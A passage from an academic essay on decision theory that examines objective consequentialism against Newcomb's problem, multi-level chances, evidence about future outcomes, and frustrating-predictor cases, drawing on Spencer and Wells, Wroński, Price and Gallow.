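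In a 2018 blog post, *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz uses the moral "ought" to argue against evidential theory. He asks us to measure the contents of the boxes in units of moral value and imagine an agent who cares about exactly what is morally valuable. She knows that two-boxing would lead to the better result, so she knows that she objectively ought to do it. According to evidential theory, two-boxing is nevertheless irrational. Schwarz admits that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. He thinks the same problem affects every decision theory that favours one-boxing. The problem also extends beyond consequentialism, because almost any sensible moral theory can be restated in consequentialist form.

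A reader's comment on the post cites a 2013 paper by Wolpert and Benford, who argue that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are assuming different probabilistic structures. Perhaps the one-boxer treats the predictor as if it could see her choice before filling the box. The reconstructed rule can allow for this with an added chance hypothesis on which the contents depend on her choice. On that hypothesis, one-boxing is better by 999,000 if the predictor never errs. On the other hypotheses, two-boxing is better by 1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected objective value if her credence in the added hypothesis exceeds 0.001. A real person might well be that confident that there is a trick, and could then take one box without accepting evidential theory. Schwarz's agent cannot, because she is certain that her choice does not affect the contents.

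His argument also assumes that two-boxing has more objective value, which a one-boxer could deny. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that an option's objective value is the value an agent would expect from it if she knew every relevant fact about which her choice gives her no evidence. The contents of the opaque box are not among these facts, so one-boxing would have more objective value. Spencer and Wells reply with a choice among three boxes. The middle one contains $9, the right-hand one $10 and the left-hand one nothing, but the agent does not know which of the outer boxes has the money. Intuitively, the right-hand box is objectively best. But if she thinks her hunches are slightly better than chance, her choice gives her some evidence about the outer boxes. Their contents then no longer count in the calculation, and the middle box becomes "objectively" best. This reply seems especially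 strong against someone who starts where Oddie and Menzies do, because they want a value that does not depend on how things seem to the agent, and here a small change in her confidence in her hunches changes which option is best.

*Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* does not assume that two-boxing has more objective value. Ahmed and Spencer rely instead on the principle that, if options have objective values, an agent may always choose an option that she is certain has the most. They reject the simple argument from Newcomb's problem and a second argument from "Expectationism", but defend a third, from what they call Newcombizability. They conclude that if options have objective values of any kind, evidential theory will sometimes forbid an option that the agent is certain is objectively best. Spencer and Wells describe Ahmed as a committed one-boxer, so presumably he is inclined to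 give up objective values, while Spencer would give up evidential theory.

Oddie and Menzies would have to reject evidential theory, because keeping it would mean giving up objective value, the foundation of their moral theory. Someone with no prior commitment to objective value can accept the same argument and keep evidential theory. The argument therefore shows what objectivists must believe about Newcomb's problem, but it gives a determined one-boxer no reason to become an objectivist.

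### The one-boxer's greater wealth

One-boxers reply by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. With a 99% reliable predictor, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000.

These averages are the evidential expected values of the two options, so claiming that a rational agent must choose the option with the higher average assumes evidential theory. One-boxers have a better argument if they say that their wealth needs explaining and suggest that they are rich because they choose well. Spencer and Wells instead explain the wealth by where people choose. Most one-boxers choose in rooms that contain more than $1,000,000, and most two-boxers choose in rooms that contain only $1,000. Someone who chooses badly in a rich room will usually leave with more than someone who chooses well in a poor one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First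 Decision Theories*, takes the question about riches more seriously, but he also denies that it vindicates evidential theory, because evidential theorists' success in Newcomb problems does not generalise.

The objection becomes more pressing if the payoffs are lives saved instead of dollars, since a consequentialist can hardly be indifferent to the fact that one-boxers save more people. Part of the answer is that what the agent should do under the reconstructed rule depends on when she decides. Suppose that on the day before the prediction, she could take a pill that would make her certain to choose one box. The pill would influence the prediction, so taking it would have an objective value of 990,000, compared with 11,000 for remaining a two-boxer, and she should take it. Without that opportunity, and once the predictor has acted, she should take both boxes. These recommendations concern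 different decisions, and only the earlier decision affects how much the opaque box contains. This is the reply to a one-boxer who finds it odd that a moral theory would recommend acquiring a disposition and also condemn the act that results from it.

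## Cases in which the rule gives doubtful advice

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know the chances of the outcomes, but each outcome has only one chance at the time of choice. The rule is harder to apply when an outcome seems to have several chances at the same moment. Wroński raises this difficulty against objective consequentialism.

### Outcomes with more than one chance

Suppose a gardener crosses two plants, each carrying two different versions of the gene for each of two traits. By Mendel's laws, the chance that a particular offspring will have matching copies for both traits is 0.25. But if physics is deterministic, the exact state of the particles involved already settles the outcome, so the chance is 1 or 0. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. Several philosophers of science have replied that a probability like the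 0.25 here does everything a chance is supposed to do, including guiding reasonable credence. Wroński agrees with them and concludes that one event can have two chances.

His main example is John, a gambler who has promised the day's winnings to charity. A machine will throw two dice if he presses a button. Two ones ("snake-eyes") will double his winnings, and any other result will lose them all. Stopping now is worth 1, doubling the money 1.5, and losing it 0. The dice are fair, so the higher-level chance of snake-eyes is 1/36. Pressing the button then has an objective value of 1.5/36, or about 0.04, and stopping is better. But if the machine's particles happen to be in a state from which pressing the button will produce snake-eyes, the microphysical chance of snake-eyes is 1. Pressing then has an objective value of 1.5 and is better than stopping.

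If an objectivist counted only microphysical chances, every chance in a deterministic world would be 0 or 1. Objective value would then always equal actual value, and Oddie and Menzies's ideal would be the same as Feldman's. They therefore have a reason to want higher-level chances to count.

The conflict affects the ideal more than it affects John's decision. He cannot see the particles, so if he uses microphysical chances, his credence that the button will produce snake-eyes should be 1/36. The expected objective value of pressing is again about 0.04. Under the rule for uncertain agents, he should stop, whichever chances he uses, but this doesn't settle which option is objectively best.

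Wroński considers the view that in such cases there is no fact about what John ought to do. He rejects it because he thinks most chancy situations have at least two levels, so people would rarely have obligations. He also rejects the view that John both ought to press and ought to stop, since John cannot do both. Lewis's Principal Principle does not settle the matter either, because it specifies what John's credence should be conditional on either chance alone, but not conditional on both.

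Wroński's argument for higher-level chances starts from the idea that we usually blame people for what they cause. On one influential account, which Menzies developed with Christian List in 2009, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. Causation of this kind plausibly holds between higher-level events. If someone shoots a person, we blame him for pulling the trigger, not for putting the gun, bullet and victim into one exact microphysical state, which he could not have controlled. If moral evaluation follows blame and blame follows causation, the higher-level chances are the relevant ones.

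Wroński admits that this argument makes what counts as maximising value depend partly on blame, although a pure consequentialist cares only about maximising value. Many consequentialists also think that people can act wrongly without being blameworthy, and he expects them to have little interest in the argument. It is not conclusive even in John's case, because the machine is already in a particular microphysical state when John decides. Wroński suggests that anyone dissatisfied with the solution should abandon objective consequentialism.

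The problem may not depend on determinism, though determinism makes it vivid. Wroński describes a case where a police officer must choose where to send extra patrols. The chance of crime is higher at the railway station according to neighbourhood statistics, but higher on a quiet street given where particular residents are that day and what condition they are in. He does not rest his argument on this example, because showing that both numbers are really chances would take further work.

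Higher-level chances also cause trouble if John learns more about the machine. Suppose an engineer scans it and tells him that pressing the button will produce snake-eyes. The higher-level chance is still 1/36, so under a rule that uses it, he should stop, even though he knows that pressing would double the charity's money.

### Evidence that the chances leave out

The same trouble can arise when the agent is certain of an outcome's chance. Suppose Anna can pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if a fair coin lands heads. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time predicts heads. By the chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, so under the reconstructed rule she should decline. By her credence of 0.99 in heads, it is worth 0.99 × 100 − 60 = 39. The forecast could affect the rule's advice only by changing her credences about the coin's chance of landing heads. It doesn't, because she is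 certain that the coin is fair.

Lewis let inadmissible evidence of this kind override known chances in fixing credence, but he had "no firm views" about how his causal decision theory should apply to agents who have it. Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that these cases reveal a conflict in Lewis's position. Price does not discuss Oddie and Menzies, but his argument bears on any rule that combines credences with objective chances.

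In Price's example, God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100 and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan adds, truthfully, that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when she bets. The expected values of betting on heads and tails are $50 and $25 if calculated from the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if calculated from her evidence.

If the agent has to bet, Lewis can say that her credence in tails should be 0.99 and that she should bet on tails. If she may also decline, she learns from Satan's remark only how the coin is likely to land if she bets, and under Lewis's causal theory she cannot use credences that are conditional on her act. She is left with a credence of 0.5 and should bet on heads. Price finds it implausible that the freedom to turn down free money should change which bet she ought to make. Lewis could avoid this result only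 by giving up his view of inadmissible evidence or his decision theory.

Price thinks the agent should follow her evidence, both here and in the classic Newcomb's problem, where he favours taking one box. He compares two-boxers to an imaginary objectivist who stubbornly keeps betting on heads, loses nearly every time, and explains that the rewards were reserved for the irrational. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu describe a similar hardliner, who sees in a crystal ball that a coin will land tails and still accepts an even bet on heads. They know of nobody who defends this position about chance, but anyone who applies the reconstructed rule without amendment is committed to it.

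Oddie and Menzies could avoid the hardliner's position by adopting Ned Hall's view of chance. Hall denies that any evidence is inadmissible and compares chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging what evidence supports. Anna should then use the chance of heads given the forecast, which is 0.99, and the bet is worth 39. Price points out that this works only if chance by definition responds to evidence as a reasonable person would. That is awkward for a theory that starts from what is best however things seem to the agent, because Anna and a friend who had not heard the forecast would get different "objective" values for the same bet.

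In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow gives a different reply, arguing that foreknowledge poses no new problem for causal decision theory as long as causal theorists are careful about what would happen if the agent acted differently. In one of his cases, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 for heads, and an oracle has said that the coin will land tails. Someone who uses only the chances will value the bet at $25 whatever the oracle says. Gallow calls this terrible advice and blames it on the assumption that the probability of an outcome, if you were to bet, is always its chance given that you bet.

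An example from Sidney Morgenbesser shows why Gallow rejects that assumption. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems certain that you would have won if you had bet, even though the chance of winning was 0.5. Your bet would not have affected the toss, so we hold the result fixed when we imagine you betting. Gallow says causal theorists must hold fixed everything the agent's choice does not affect. Anna should therefore consider two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads and the bet gains $40, and that it lands tails and the bet loses $60. Her credences are 0.99 in heads and 0.01 in tails, so the bet has a value of $39 and she should take it.

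Gallow's defence does not cover every causal theory. He says that versions like Lewis's, which use the chance of an outcome given the act, may still face new problems. The reconstructed rule also uses these chances, so it needs the same amendment.

The amendment would also change the ideal. In the charity example, Anna's coin favoured heads but was going to land tails, so by the standard of objective chances she should have called heads. Under the amendment, she would have to hold the result fixed because her call does not affect the toss, and calling tails would then have the greater objective value as well as the greater actual value. Objective value could differ from actual value only where the agent's choice affects the outcome but leaves it to chance, as when a doctor prescribes a drug whose effects are truly random. The amendment would give Oddie and Menzies better advice about forecasts,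 but it would remove much of the difference between their ideal and Feldman's.

Even then, some cases with an oracle remain difficult. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if she flips it, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin has a 2/3 chance of tails, and if she flips it, she wins and loses nothing. An oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. Given the chances, flipping the black coin has an expected value of $30, so under the unamended rule she should flip it, although she can be sure that she will lose $90 if she does.

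Gallow warns against concluding that she should obviously flip the white coin, because which coin the oracle foresaw depends on which one she flips. If she is going to flip the white coin, the oracle's words are about that coin and give her no evidence about how the black one would have landed. The black coin would then have been a good bet, worth $30. If her credence that she will flip the black coin is *p*, its value on Gallow's version of causal theory is −90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 120*p*. Flipping it looks better when *p* is below 0.25 and worse when *p* is above 0.25. On this theory, she should avoid whichever choice she is confident she will make. Gallow considers this a real defect but an old one, since a reliable predictor can cause it without any news from the future.

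### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells describe a predictor of this sort, called the Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. She knows all this and knows that the Frustrater is reliable.

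| Option | Objective value if it predicted A | Objective value if it predicted B | Objective value if it predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under the reconstructed rule, she should never take the envelope. On every hypothesis, the objective values of the two boxes add up to 100, so their expected objective values do too, whatever her credences are. At least one box therefore has an expected objective value of 50 or more, and the envelope's is always 40. But people who take a box almost always find it empty, and people who take the envelope get $40. The rule's advice is also unstable. As she becomes confident that she will take A, she should expect the money to be in B, and if she turns to B, she should expect it to be in A.

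Spencer and Wells think a rational agent must take the envelope. They also describe a more ordinary version, in which a commuter can go home by ferry or by one of two highways. She knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but not which is which. She also believes that other commuters think as she does, so whichever highway she chooses is likely to be the slow one.

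A two-boxer might suspect that the envelope is attractive for the same bad reason as one-boxing, namely that people who choose it end up richer. Spencer and Wells answer this with a related case. An agent can press a white or a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the box for the button it expects her not to press, and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor is right about 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Right-handers therefore average $15 and left-handers $50, even though pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more, wherever the $100 is. Every room contains exactly $105, so the difference cannot be explained by some agents having more money available to them, as it can in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells conclude that left-handers do better because they choose more wisely.

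This conclusion is hard for an objectivist to accept. Jill knows that the safe drug is not the best option, but she does not know which of the others is better. The left-hander, by contrast, knows that pressing the same button with her other hand has more objective value than the option she takes.

Spencer and Wells argue that expected value, like actual value, should guide an agent only if she has "stable access" to it, meaning that she would still know which option has the most of it on the supposition that she takes that option. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes this test. In the Frustrater, neither box does, because supposing that she will take one makes the other look better. They conclude that the causal rule is correct where the agent has stable access and irrelevant where she does not. Spencer and Wells agree that the fullest box is objectively best, so Oddie and Menzies could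 accept this limit without changing their ideal, but they would then need another rule for agents who lack stable access.

It is difficult to find a rule that recommends both two-boxing and taking the envelope. Evidential theory recommends the envelope but also one-boxing, and standard causal theory recommends two-boxing but never the envelope. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems to show this difficulty. In their case the boxes contain $200 between them, and the agent may take a box, take the envelope, or pay $20 for the envelope. If a second predictor expected her to pay, it has added $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box.

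Paying does not put any money in the envelope, so a two-boxer should think it a waste of $20. The boxes are just as frustrating as before, so someone who would take the envelope in the original case should still avoid them. Someone who accepts both judgments should therefore take the envelope without paying. But evidential theory recommends paying, which brings $60 compared with $40 for taking the envelope free, and causal theory recommends a box. Borchert and Spencer prove that no weighted average of the two theories' values recommends taking the envelope free. Gallow's 2020 theory recommends a box and Spencer's 2021 theory recommends paying, although both philosophers hoped for a theory that recommends two-boxing as well as taking the envelope.

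Oddie and Menzies's remark about near misses suggests another possible rule, on which the agent assesses each option's shortfall using her credences given that she takes that option. If she instead averages shortfalls with her present credences, the remark supports the existing rule and favours a box. On the new rule, if she takes a box, she should expect the other to contain $100, a shortfall of 100. If she takes the envelope, she should expect $50 in each box, a shortfall of 10. This rule therefore favours the envelope, and in Newcomb's problem it favours taking both boxes. It also gives the desired answer in Borchert and Spencer's case, where, with perfectly reliable predictors, the shortfalls are 200 for a box, 80 for paying and 60 for taking the envelope free.

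But this method fails in a case that Spencer and Wells take from Skyrms. An agent chooses one of three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor expected her to choose J, J contains $1 and the others nothing. If the prediction was K, K contains $9, L contains $10 and J is empty. If it was L, the amounts in K and L are reversed. Choosing J should involve no shortfall, while choosing K or L should involve a shortfall of $1, so the method recommends J. It does so even if she is almost certain that she will choose K or L, and hence that J is empty. If the shells held lives instead of dollars, the method would recommend an option she expected to save nobody over one she expected to save at least nine people.
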